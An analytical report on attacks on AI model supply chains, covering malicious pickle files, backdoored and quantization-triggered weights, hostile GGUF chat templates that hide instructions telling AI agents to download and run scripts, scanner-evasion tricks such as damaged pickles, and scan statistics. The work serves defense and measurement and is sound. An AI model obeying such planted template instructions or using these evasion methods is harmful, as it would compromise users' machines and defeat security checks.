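# Are sophisticated attacks on AI model supply chains already happening?

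## What an AI supply chain is and what makes an attack on it sophisticated

An AI supply chain is everything a model passes through on its way to a user: training data, code packages, build systems, weight files, public repositories and the programs that load them. In a supply chain attack, the attacker corrupts something the victim trusts and will fetch and run, instead of breaking in directly. Ordinary software has a history of such attacks. In 2020, intruders planted code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software, and those updates reached about 18,000 organisations. The US government later named the intruders as Russia's foreign intelligence service.

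An AI supply chain includes suppliers that ordinary software does not have. For example, many developers adapt a finished model made by someone they don't know. Nobody can read a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, the way a programmer reads code. Whether sophisticated attacks on this supply chain are already happening depends partly on the incidents and partly on how the terms are defined, because "supply chain attack" can describe both a stolen password and a two-year infiltration.

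### From training data to a laptop

Suppose a company trains a small language model and gives it away, and a student runs it on a laptop. The company starts with text, much of it scraped from the web or bought. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) points out that most organisations cannot afford to collect and label enough data themselves, so they rely on public and commercial datasets. Anyone who can get material into those sources can attempt data poisoning, which means planting material in training data to change what a model learns. One aim of poisoning is to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In a laboratory example that Smith and Ingram reproduce, a yellow square stuck on a stop sign makes an image model read it as a speed limit sign.

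The company's engineers then write training code on top of frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which pull in many smaller packages from public indexes. An attacker can publish a package under a name that the installer will fetch by mistake, as someone did with PyTorch's test builds in late 2022, or take over a genuine package. A release pipeline is the automated system that builds, tests and publishes a package. An attacker who controls it can publish a package containing code that isn't in the source files.

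Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with write access to the file can change them. The original file is probably too large for a laptop, so somebody, often a volunteer with no connection to the company that trained the model, compresses it by storing each number less precisely, for instance in 8 bits instead of 32. Smith and Ingram treat this compression as another point of entry for attackers. Academic teams have built models that behave well at full size but misbehave once compressed.

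The compressed copy goes to a model repository, a public site where anyone can upload and download models. The largest, Hugging Face, hosted more than 2.1 million models when *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) surveyed it. Here an attacker can upload a file under a deceptive name or steal the account of a trusted publisher. Finally, the student opens the file in a loading program, and a flaw or dangerous feature in that program can give the attacker control of the laptop and every document and password on it.

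The supply chain also includes chips and servers, but tampering with hardware requires physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long presence on site. In the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) judged it much harder for low-skilled attackers than corrupting software.

### Why opening a model file can run a program

To share a model, one program writes it to disk and another rebuilds it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes pickle, a Python file format, as the default for PyTorch weights. A pickle file stores a series of instructions for reconstructing an object, and some of those instructions can look up a function on the user's machine and call it with inputs taken from the file. Python allows this because rebuilding a complicated object may require a function call, but an attacker can use the same mechanism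 to call a function that deletes files or opens a connection to the attacker. The function runs when the user loads the model, even if they never give it a prompt.

A program loading a pickle carries out each instruction as it reads it, without first checking that the file is sound, as a security researcher explained in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*. A harmful instruction near the start therefore runs even if the rest of the file is broken. Programmers have long known about the danger, but Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (September 2025) still called the use of pickle a pervasive problem. (Trail of Bits is a security company, and the post promotes its own tool, but the academic survey by Digregorio and colleagues found the same reliance on pickle across the major frameworks.) PyTorch offers a restricted mode that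 accepts only arrays of numbers and simple values. The user then has to get the model's architecture, the code that connects the numbers, from somewhere else, and if that source is untrustworthy too, the user still risks running harmful code.

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed to replace pickle, stores a header followed by the model's numbers. The header lists each array's name, type, shape and position in the file, and the loading program uses it to copy the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so a safetensors file cannot run code on loading unless the loading program has a bug. Hugging Face advises users to adopt safetensors and to keep pickle files out of production systems. However, a safetensors file can still contain a model with a backdoor, because the format does not restrict what the numbers are.

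Weight files also usually come with other files. A model with an unusual architecture may include its own Python files, which the loading library will run if the user sets an option that permits it. Anyone who copies the loading command from the model's page with that option included lets the uploader's code run with their own privileges. PyTorch Hub, a loading service built into PyTorch, goes further. According to Digregorio and colleagues, it downloads a code repository and runs the loading script inside it, with no automated scan.

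The same team found six previously unknown flaws in two systems marketed as safe, which describe a model as structured text: the "safe mode" of the Keras framework and a storage library named Skops. Each flaw let a crafted model run an attacker's code. In one case, Keras accepted the name of an ordinary system function where the file should have named a layer of the network. Keras has since tightened its checks, but Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary. A data-only format lowers the risk considerably, but the program that interprets the data can still reintroduce it.

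The student's file is most likely in GGUF, a single-file format for running language models locally. A GGUF file contains the model's weights and its settings, including a chat template. The chat template is a small script that combines the user's message, the earlier conversation and any standing instructions into the one continuous text the model receives, with markers to show who is speaking. It runs every time the user sends a message. Someone who edits the template can insert an instruction that the user never sees, while the weights stay identical to the original. Whether the script can also reach the rest of the computer depends on how tightly the loading program restricts it.

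### Four kinds of attack

Hosting abuse means using an AI platform to store malware or stolen data, without attacking people who load models. The attacker wants a file server that company firewalls allow. A malicious model file is uploaded as a model but harms the machine of whoever loads or runs it. Pipeline compromise means taking over a legitimate project, account or build system so that its users receive the attacker's code. Model tampering means changing weights or training data so that the model itself behaves as the attacker wants.

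Some attacks don't fit neatly into one kind. Editing a chat template is a borderline case of model tampering, because it changes the model's answers but not its weights. An intruder might also combine two kinds by stealing a publisher's account and using it to distribute a tampered model.

Two attacks of the same kind can involve very different levels of skill, as the invented examples below show.

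| Kind | A crude version | A skilled version |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting abuse | One person stores a well-known virus under a new account | A criminal group rotates many accounts and makes its traffic look like model downloads |
| Malicious model file | An uploader copies a published pickle trick and waits for downloads | A file exploits an unpublished flaw in a loading program and acts only on chosen machines |
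| Pipeline compromise | A stranger finds a password in public code and publishes one bad release | An attacker earns a maintainer's trust over years |
| Model tampering | A prankster retrains an open model to insult people and uploads it again | Altered weights pass the usual tests and misbehave only on a rare trigger |

The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated attacks through software and machine-learning components as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, because so much AI development relies on open-source code that anyone can contribute to or imitate. These ratings are judgments about how feasible it is to steal research secrets this way, not counts of incidents. Still, if amateurs can carry out such an attack, the fact that one happened isn't evidence that it was sophisticated.

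### Five tests of sophistication

Better criteria for judging an attack's sophistication are the access it required, the novelty of its technique, how well it was hidden, the choice of target and the resources behind it.

An attacker's access can range from a free account, which is enough to upload to a public repository, to the right to publish new versions of a package that millions of machines install. How the attacker got that access also matters, because carefully cultivating an insider takes far more effort than using a leaked password, even when both give the same access.

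An attack's novelty depends on what was public at the time. Repeating a technique from a conference talk shows less sophistication than discovering a new flaw. But people outside government can find new flaws too. Digregorio and colleagues found their six by reading open-source code by hand.

Concealment covers how the harmful part is disguised, any checks that keep it dormant under inspection, and how long it went undetected. The evidence on this test is the most skewed, because investigators can only examine attacks that somebody noticed. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) warns that an analysis of detected operations would systematically underestimate advanced ones. Many of the national security experts interviewed for the report said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

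An attacker may compromise whatever machines they can reach, or may target a particular company or kind of user. A widely distributed attack can still be targeted, since code can reach thousands of machines and act on only a handful.

RAND's 2024 study ranks the resources behind an attack on a scale of five "operational capacities", which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce. Each level describes an operation that takes roughly the effort shown.

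| Level | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access | Professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
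| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access; or an insider with fewer means | Well-known criminal groups, industrial espionage, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state support such as legal cover | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
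| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The few highest priorities of the most capable states |

The scale grades operations, so a cheap, careless attack ranks low even if a state agency runs it. RAND describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum. It designed them for the theft of model weights, and left training-data poisoning off its list of attack methods because it considered poisoning less relevant to theft. The scale's criteria of people, time and money are still useful for grading other attacks.

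An incident's level is harder to determine than the table suggests, because outsiders can see the code and perhaps the dates, but not how many people the attacker employed. A state can also reuse tools it has already built at little extra cost, as RAND notes, so a modest operation may rest on an enormous earlier investment. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues concluded in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that the AI capabilities of April 2026 made offensive cyber operations far more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. Polished code is therefore weaker evidence of an experienced team than it was when RAND drew up the scale.

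No formula combines the five tests, and an attack doesn't have to do well on all of them to be sophisticated. Planned attacks differ from lucky ones by doing well on several tests at once, especially access and concealment.

### The XZ Utils backdoor as a yardstick

The clearest case for comparison is an attack on ordinary software, the compression library XZ Utils. Most versions of the Linux operating system include it, and for years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs the attack from public emails and code changes.

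In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a small, harmless improvement, then continued to contribute useful work. From April 2022 one or more people using the names Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the project's mailing list that changes were too slow and that the project needed a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that this was an unpaid hobby, but the complaints continued. The email addresses behind many of them appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases, and Cox thinks they were probably fakes meant to push Collin into sharing control. By the end of December 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a release.

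Judged by how hard the access was to get, this attack is about as demanding as attacks on open-source software get. The attacker gained a real maintainer's rights through fourteen months of competent work and a staged pressure campaign, without stealing a password.

In February 2024, Jia Tan added the harmful code inside compressed files that looked like samples for testing the library. The description of the folder that held them had long said that many of its files were handmade and had no readable source. The script that unpacked and activated the code was not in the public source repository, only in the packaged release, where extra build scripts are normal. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, found that the script acted only during the building of packages for certain Linux systems, which Freund thought was probably meant to hinder investigators.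 The finished backdoor also stayed inactive when it detected some debugging tools.

SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote Linux machine, does not itself use XZ, but several Linux distributions had modified it to work with a system component that did. Through this link, the backdoor replaced a function that SSH calls while checking a login key. Anyone holding the attacker's secret key could then run commands on the machine without logging in. Cox described the attack as apparently the first serious known supply chain attack on widely used open-source software. Even if it was not the first, few earlier attacks had combined a false identity, a sabotaged build and a hidden login.

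The XZ attack failed because Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer working on something else, noticed that logins on a test version of Debian Linux were using too much processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. He found that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the new library, up from 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March 2024. He said he was not a security researcher. By then, the bad versions had reached mostly pre-release systems. The Intercept (2024) credited his accidental discovery with averting a large-scale security catastrophe.

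The attack was very well hidden from people reading the source code, but poorly hidden from a person timing a login. Haste may have contributed to this weakness. In late February 2024, a developer proposed removing the link between XZ and the system component, which would have defeated the attack. Cox relays one researcher's speculation that this proposal made the attacker hurry.

The attacker's choice of target is harder to score. The attack was distributed indiscriminately, but only the holder of one key could use the result, which suggests the attacker wanted reach first and meant to choose victims later. Nobody has publicly established who those victims would have been.

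RAND's scale is hard to apply to an operation's resources when its length and its other requirements point to different levels. This operation lasted more than two years, longer than the several months RAND lists for OC3 or the one year for OC4. But one patient person could have played every part for very little money. OC3 to OC4 is a reasonable guess, supported much better by the duration than by any evidence about headcount or budget.

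### What counts as happening in practice

An attack counts as happening in practice if it has a real target or a harmful intent. XZ qualifies, although no victim is publicly known, because someone who only wanted to illustrate a weakness would not spend two years deceiving a maintainer. A proof of concept is a demonstration by a researcher or bug hunter that is not meant to harm real victims. It can be technically brilliant without being evidence of what attackers are doing.

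It is hard to tell researchers' uploads from criminals' on model repositories, because both groups use the same public upload feature. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside a weight file is not always malicious. A DeepLearning.AI news item, *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, reported that many flagged models seemed to come from a South Korean research network, which suggested that security researchers had made them. Investigators have to infer intent from what the code would do (display a harmless message, or send passwords to a stranger), who uploaded it, and any effort to get real users to load it. When these clues conflict, it is reasonable to classify the intent as unclear.

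Claims about real attacks also differ in how well they have been checked. A reported attack rests on the word of whoever published it, often a security company with a product to sell. An attack is confirmed when the victim, the platform or an independent investigator with access to the evidence has verified it. It is attributed when someone has established which person, group or state carried it out, though the evidence for an attribution can be strong or weak. XZ went from reported to confirmed within a day, after other specialists examined the code and the Linux company Red Hat announced that a test version of its Fedora system had shipped the backdoored library. Commentators have suggested that a state intelligence service was responsible, because the attacker was patient and disciplined, but nobody has publicly proved who Jia Tan was, so the attack remains unattributed.

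## Repository scans, incident databases and surveys

The XZ Utils case gives a sense of what attackers can do, but not of how often they do it. For AI models, researchers can partly measure this by downloading public models in bulk and inspecting them. Several groups have done this on Hugging Face. Their totals range from 5 malicious models on the whole site to 51,700 "unsafe/suspicious" ones, mostly because the groups counted different things.

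### How researchers have counted

In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched more than 705,000 of the roughly 752,000 models listed on Hugging Face in July 2024. Their tool, MalHug, extracts suspicious code from model files and dataset-loading scripts, traces how data moves through it, and compares the result with known attack patterns. It identified 91 malicious models, or about 1 in 7,700. Hugging Face has more than quadrupled in size since then, so the figure is mostly of historical interest.

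*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) cites that total but takes a different approach. Its tool, ModelShield, loads each model in an isolated process, runs it on an invented input of the right type (such as a random image for a vision model) and records every request the process makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or contacting another machine. It then separates the model's requests from those of the surrounding software and compares the model's requests with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. One pattern is reading a private login key, connecting to an outside machine and sending data to it. ModelShield does not flag a model that contains a suspicious instruction but does nothing harmful when run.

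Ali and Case applied this to models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 on Hugging Face, 30,000 on ModelScope (a Chinese repository run by Alibaba) and 10,000 on Kaggle. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, and described two of them as real-world malware. Their data availability statement mentions four such samples. The other two come from a Hugging Face run that continued until 19 August and covered another 224,164 models, 105 of them malicious.

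Ali and Case found no malicious models on ModelScope or Kaggle. At Hugging Face's rate, they should have found about 12 on ModelScope and 4 on Kaggle, so finding none is unlikely to be luck. But if only real-world malware counts, that rate predicts fewer than one find on the two sites combined, so criminals could be just as active there as on Hugging Face without the scan detecting them.

The newest scan also has the widest coverage. On 26 November 2026, the security research site malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and parsed 572,184 chat templates without running them. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), it found five malicious models, all in the GGUF format and from two accounts. Two had a Windows remote-control program attached to the weights and a template designed to get the user to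 start it. The other three had templates containing instructions for AI agents to download and run a script.

Other people have also counted malicious chat templates, using different definitions. An analysis reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, searched more than 116,000 GGUF models for templates that could run code on the user's machine. About 70 contained suspicious text, but only one was dangerous, and that was a researcher's own exploit. *Canary*, a web page, claims 24 malicious templates in 185,000 models. It counts templates that change what a model tells the user without running any code. The page is anonymous and undated, so its claim deserves little weight, but a search for code would miss this kind of tampering.

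A widely repeated figure of 1,574 suspicious models comes from a study of model names, which researchers at Chinese universities presented at a software conference in Norway in June 2025. They compared the names of 1,020,755 Hugging Face models with those of the 100 most downloaded, looking for typosquatting, where someone picks a name close to a trusted one and hopes users will mistype or misread it. They called 1,574 models "potentially malicious", but only 10.4% of these, about 164, had suspicious and harmful characteristics. Many innocent models also have similar names, because people who adapt a popular model tend to keep most of its name. The researchers also found 302 look-alike organisation accounts and judged 4.8% of them, about 15, to be explicitly malicious.

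The largest totals come from Protect AI, a security company that scans Hugging Face in partnership with the site. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and identified 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" across 51,700 models, or nearly seven per flagged model. One kind of issue appears in an earlier Protect AI scan of over 400,000 models, which found 3,354 that "use functions which can execute arbitrary code". The presence of such functions shows what a file can do but does not establish that anyone meant harm.

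Protect AI publishes its results in a database called Insights DB, which sorts models into safe, suspicious and unsafe. Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats*, the current documentation for the database, explains how users can dispute a finding. In January 2026, Nguyen, Le and Babar collected the database's list of flagged models for *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) and got 16,977, about a third of the 51,700 that Protect AI had announced nine months earlier. Neither source explains the difference. The announced total may include models that owners have since deleted or that the company has reclassified, but that is a guess. In May 2026 The Next Web (2026) still cited the 51,700 figure to support a claim that the problem "has scaled", but a single total from a year earlier cannot show growth.

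### Why the rates differ by a factor of thousands

The table converts the main results into finds per 100,000 models. The rates are simple divisions of the published counts.

| Scan | Models or repositories covered | What counted as a find | Finds | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insights DB, to April 2025 | 1.41 million | A file the scanner rated unsafe or suspicious | 51,700 | 3,700 |
| Look-alike names, 2025 | 1,020,755 | A name close to a popular model's | 1,574 | 154 |
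| Look-alike names, harmful ones only | 1,020,755 | The same, with suspicious and harmful characteristics | About 164 | 16 |
| MalHug, 2024 | Over 705,000 | Code that matched patterns of attack | 91 | 13 |
| ModelShield, March to May 2026 | 105,000 on Hugging Face | Harmful behaviour when run | 41 | 39 |
| ModelShield, later run to August 2026 | 224,164 on Hugging Face | Harmful behaviour when run | 105 | 47 |
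| ModelShield, both runs, real-world malware only | 329,164 on Hugging Face | The same, in the authors' judgment not a demonstration | 4 | 1.2 |
| malspark, November 2026 | 3,273,389 | A hostile chat template, with or without an attached program | 5 | 0.15 |

The highest rate is about 24,000 times the lowest. The rates measure different things, and a finding that counts under one definition often doesn't count under another.

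ModelShield and malspark are the clearest example. ModelShield cannot load GGUF files and runs only on Linux, so it would have missed all five of malspark's models. The 41 models that Ali and Case list are pickle files and close relatives of pickle, such as PyTorch, Joblib and NumPy files, so they have no hostile chat templates for malspark to find. Twenty-nine of the 41 were still online in September 2026, two months before malspark scanned all of Hugging Face and reported five models. Malspark's total therefore covers only models with one kind of attack, not all malicious models on the site.

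Malspark's count falls even further short of covering all malware on Hugging Face. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign that the security company JFrog uncovered within days of malspark's scan. The attackers set up at least 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, pages that normally host model demonstrations, to lead people looking for Roblox cheats to password-stealing malware elsewhere. Malspark did not scan Spaces, and most of the campaign's activity came after 26 November anyway. The campaign was hosting abuse, but one group produced about 700 times as many malicious pages as malspark found malicious models.

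The timing of a scan also affects the rates. Malspark used a snapshot, so it could not detect anything that Hugging Face or the uploader had already removed. Ali and Case examined models soon after upload and caught one of the two later malware samples within an hour and the other within three. Hugging Face then disabled access to the second. If a site removes malicious files quickly, a snapshot will contain few or none of them even if attackers upload new ones every day.

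None of these scans would reliably find a careful attacker. Ali and Case acknowledge that ModelShield can miss code that runs only on a particular input, on a particular kind of machine or after a delay. Targeted attacks are likely to use such triggers. The scans also looked mainly for harmful code and instructions, so a model file that was normal except for altered weights would pass. Finding few sophisticated attacks is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare.

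### Demonstrations counted as malware

In the list of 41 malicious models, 33 have names containing "bypass", "poc" (proof of concept) or "rce" (remote code execution, which means running commands on someone else's machine). Several of the others contain the word "test". These names suggest testing rather than crime, because a criminal who wanted strangers to load a file would be unlikely to call it a scanner bypass. Four accounts uploaded 22 of the 41 models, and one of those accounts uploaded nine, apparently to test different Python functions systematically against a scanner.

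Ali and Case call these models malicious because of what they do when run. That rule is defensible for a security tool, which cannot determine why somebody uploaded a file, and a demonstration that connects to a stranger's server is risky to run whatever the motive. But the rule also covers very mild behaviour. ModelShield at first classified one of the 41 models as harmless, and Ali and Case added it to their total after a language model flagged it. Its hidden command only runs `touch`, a standard program that creates an empty file or updates a file's date.

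Security companies are partly responsible for the supply of such files. Palo Alto Networks says that over 16,000 researchers take part in its bug bounty programme, Huntr, which rewards people for reporting new ways to attack AI software. The obvious way to show that a malicious file gets past Hugging Face's scanner is to upload one, and some of these uploads are then included in the next count of malicious models. This was already happening by 2024, when JFrog found roughly 100 models that took hidden and unwanted actions on users' machines. Most appeared to be harmless proofs of concept from researchers or curious users, according to l33tdawg's repost of an Ars Technica report, *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024).

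Classifying the rest takes judgment. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) covers two models that gave an outside server control of the user's machine. Karlo Zanki of the security company ReversingLabs, who found them, thought they looked like a test of a new attack method because they did not imitate any popular model. JFrog's researchers were less sure about files of this type. In their experience, people who upload research demonstrations usually avoid causing harm, and a live connection to an outside server goes beyond a harmless demonstration. Both observations are reasonable, so the intent remains unclear.

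Even the four samples that Ali and Case describe as real-world malware are not equally convincing. One posed as a version of Qwen, a popular family of language models, and had 108 downloads in three days. Another collected details of the user's machine and sent them out, which is hostile behaviour, but its name began with "test" and nobody had downloaded it. According to Ali and Case's table, it was still online in September 2026, although Hugging Face's scanner had flagged it.

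### False alarms and the size of the true total

ModelShield's count leaves out whatever it missed, so Ali and Case ran four conventional scanners on a subset of 10,000 models to find out how much that was. These scanners read files without running them and flag any that contain functions from a list of dangerous ones. Together they flagged 565 models. Ali and Case inspected these by hand and confirmed 8 as malicious. The other 557 used a listed function for an innocent purpose.

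Only 8 of the 565 models that this group of scanners flagged were malicious (1.4%), even though the scanners wrongly flagged only about 5.6% of the harmless models (557 out of 9,992). Harmless models outnumber malicious ones by more than a thousand to one, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than there are malicious models. A scanner that caught all 8 and wrongly flagged just 0.1% of harmless models would still raise about 10 false alarms, and more than half of its flags would be wrong. This is the main reason to distrust totals of "unsafe or suspicious" models. As far as the published figures show, nobody has inspected Protect AI's 51,700 flagged models by hand. If its flags were right as rarely as those in the subset, about 730 of the models would be malicious, but this number is only an illustration because the scanners and their settings differ.

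ModelShield caught 5 of the 8 malicious models. Two of the three it missed crashed the loading software before their harmful code could run, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it. If ModelShield missed the same share in the main scan, the 41 it found there would imply a total of about 66 malicious models. Applying the subset's rate of 8 in 10,000 to the 105,000 would give about 84.

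These numbers are much less precise than they look, because they rest on eight cases. By a standard statistical calculation, a count of 8 is compatible with a true average from about 3.5 to 16. That gives a range of roughly 36 to 166 for the 105,000 Hugging Face models, and 1,100 to 5,200 for the 3.27 million repositories that malspark counted.

Counting only real-world malware gives a much lower estimate. Four samples in 329,164 models implies about 40 across all of Hugging Face, with a range of roughly 11 to 102 by the same calculation. Depending on how "malicious" is defined and on chance in sampling, the evidence is compatible with anything from about ten malicious models on the site to about five thousand.

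The uncertainty is wider still because Ali and Case do not say how they chose the 10,000 models, and recent uploads may differ from the older ones that make up most of the site. They manually checked only models that at least one scanner had flagged, so a malicious file that every scanner missed would not be among the eight. The scan also excluded the GGUF attacks. These studies cannot support a single figure for the number of malicious models on Hugging Face.

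### Why a download is not a victim

Reports of malicious models usually give a download count, which headlines often present as the number of people harmed. Malspark's headline said that its five models had "Reached 2400+ Victims", based on 2,428 downloads by 27 November. A Hong Kong news report, 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, put the total at 2,807 downloads by the time Hugging Face removed the models two days later.

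An infection required several more steps after the download. The two models with an attached Windows program account for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. Their uploader created the repositories on 22 November but did not add the hostile chat templates until 26 November, so anyone who downloaded earlier received the malware without anything to start it. Someone with the later version had to chat with the model, then paste the command at the top of its reply into PowerShell, the Windows command line. Loading the model and chatting with it did no damage. The other three models required an AI agent that had permission to run commands and followed the malicious instructions. There is no public figure for how many people reached the last step, and it could be zero.

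Download counts can also be fake. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found password-stealing malware in a repository that imitated a genuine OpenAI release. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that the repository had over 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) calls the download figure "likely artificially inflated". The attacker had good reason to inflate it, because a high count moves a repository up the site's trending list and makes it look trustworthy.

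Even a download count that nobody has inflated includes automated downloads, because security companies, academics and mirror sites all fetch models in bulk. Of the 41 models on Ali and Case's list, 35 had no downloads. The most downloaded, with 192, was openly named as a proof of concept for bypassing a scanner, so it is unlikely that 192 people chose it to do useful work. The live malware posing as Qwen had 108 downloads.

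Download counts can also be too low. One of malspark's two uploaders also put a copy on Ollama, a separate service for running models locally, and Hugging Face's total does not include downloads there. A company may download a model once and copy it to hundreds of machines. A download count is therefore a rough estimate of how far a file may have spread, and it can be far too high or far too low. Confirming that someone was harmed requires evidence from the victim, an infected machine or the attacker's server.

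### Incident databases and surveys

Incident databases also have trouble separating demonstrations from attacks, even though they start from reported events. PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face*, an entry in the security company's incident tracker, covers the two ReversingLabs models. Its summary describes them as containing working attack code and highlighting a "systemic risk". A researcher counting such entries would count this one as an attack, although the man who found the models thought they were probably a test.

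Some databases record whether a package flagged as malicious looks like security research. *MAL-2024-10727* (2024), an entry in OSV, a public database of flawed and malicious open-source packages, is headed "Malicious code in huggingface-hubs". The package's name imitates that of Hugging Face's own software library. It sent its author the user's name, the machine's name and a folder path, and had no other purpose. The analyst who supplied the entry put it in a category for packages that look like authorised security testing or research and have little potential for harm. Anyone who counts malicious AI packages by heading alone will therefore include one that they would probably leave out after reading the entry.

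MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, similarly separates case studies of incidents from case studies of exercises, in which researchers attacked a system to see whether they could. Even among the incidents, the number of entries doesn't show how often attacks happen, because a catalogue built to illustrate techniques will favour varied and instructive cases. The AI Incident Database covers harm involving any kind of AI system, but a contributor may regard the theft of a password through a malicious weight file as ordinary computer crime and not report it there.

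Surveys of companies could in principle count victims, which scans cannot do, but the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. If a questionnaire asks about "AI-related breaches", a manager might say yes because an employee pasted secrets into a chatbot, because someone stole a password to an AI service, or because a downloaded model contained malware. Only the last is a supply chain attack. Respondents can report only what their firms noticed, so surveys also miss well-hidden attacks. Surveys sponsored by security vendors need extra scrutiny, because the sponsor benefits from a high number and usually chooses the questions.

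Public code offers a more objective check on exposure. Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, for the exact names of the 16,977 models flagged in Insights DB. They found 3,757 of the names (22.1%) in more than 5,000 code repositories. None of the recurring usage patterns they extracted from the surrounding code included a step to verify where a model came from or remove anything dangerous from it.

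One flagged model, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 code repositories. Nguyen and colleagues call such models "vulnerable", and this one was flagged over the pickle format. They report no harm to its users. Its popularity is the greater danger, because anyone who took over its publisher's account could reach every project that automatically fetches the latest version.

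## Malicious models analysed case by case

Researchers have analysed only a few malicious models in enough detail to judge them on the five tests of sophistication: access, novelty, concealment, target and resources. Every uploader discussed below used an account that anyone can open for free, and none had to take over a trusted publisher's account. The cases therefore differ more on the other four tests than on access.

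### Early reverse shells

A reverse shell is a program that connects the victim's machine to an attacker's server and lets the attacker type commands on that machine. The technique is old, and it is popular because firewalls usually watch outgoing connections less closely than incoming ones. The malicious models JFrog found in early 2024 included some that opened a reverse shell when the victim loaded the file, though most of the models it found looked like harmless demonstrations.

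The two models that ReversingLabs reported in February 2025 worked the same way. Their code checked whether it was on Windows, Linux or a Mac and opened a reverse shell for that system. To get past Hugging Face's scanner, the uploader compressed the files in an unusual format and damaged the pickle partway through. The scanner reported an error and missed the dangerous function, which ran before the damaged part. ReversingLabs called this method "nullifAI". According to Help Net Security, screenshots suggest the models stayed online unnoticed for more than eight months, after which Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner.

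The odd compression also stopped PyTorch's standard loading function from opening the files, so anyone who followed the normal steps would have got an error message instead of an infection. This makes the eight months less impressive and supports the finder's view that the models were a test. Their maker had a new way to evade one scanner but no obvious way to reach victims, and nobody has reported any victims.

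### Four models that ModelShield caught in 2026

On 27 March 2026 someone uploaded a model called lqc_model to Hugging Face, with a settings file that described it as a version of Alibaba's Qwen2. A real model of that design needs about 300 MB of weights, but this file was 10.2 KB and contained only a command that opened a reverse shell to a rented Amazon server in Singapore. The command was in plain text, but the uploader had packed it in an old PyTorch format that Hugging Face's scanners could not read. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), an advisory by Ali and Case, who found the model, reports that each scanner showed either "No issue" or a scan still waiting to run. Other researchers had already published this weakness, but Ali and Case believe this is the first documented case of someone exploiting it outside research. Their tool ModelShield detected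 the model after three days.

It is unclear whether the uploader of this model meant to harm anyone. Ali and Case call it real-world malware, and its reverse shell would certainly have given a stranger control of a victim's machine. But there is little evidence that anyone was trying to lure Qwen users. The account was called NoSpaceAvailable and the organisation LQCTestingSpace, and neither name would attract somebody searching for Qwen. The advisory notes that the settings file existed only to make the standard loading command work, so the "disguise" may have been a technical requirement. The uploader changed the repository seven times on the first day and five times within eleven minutes on the second, which looks like someone fixing a file until it runs. Some of the 108 downloads may have been the uploader's own tests. Hugging Face removed the model within two days, and Amazon took action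 against the server.

The reconnaissance model that ModelShield found that spring, cgruzicka/test-lora-weights, is a weaker case still. It posed as a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that adapts an existing model. When loaded, it looked up the user's name, the machine's name and the list of accounts, copied the environment variables (settings in which developers often keep passwords and keys) and sent all of this to outside servers. In *Malicious ML Model Report*, Ali (2026) accepted that the name suggested a test but judged the behaviour malicious. Ali also thought the four server addresses might be backups for one another, but an ordinary web service often has several addresses too. Hugging Face had already flagged the model as unsafe when Ali reported it on 5 May.

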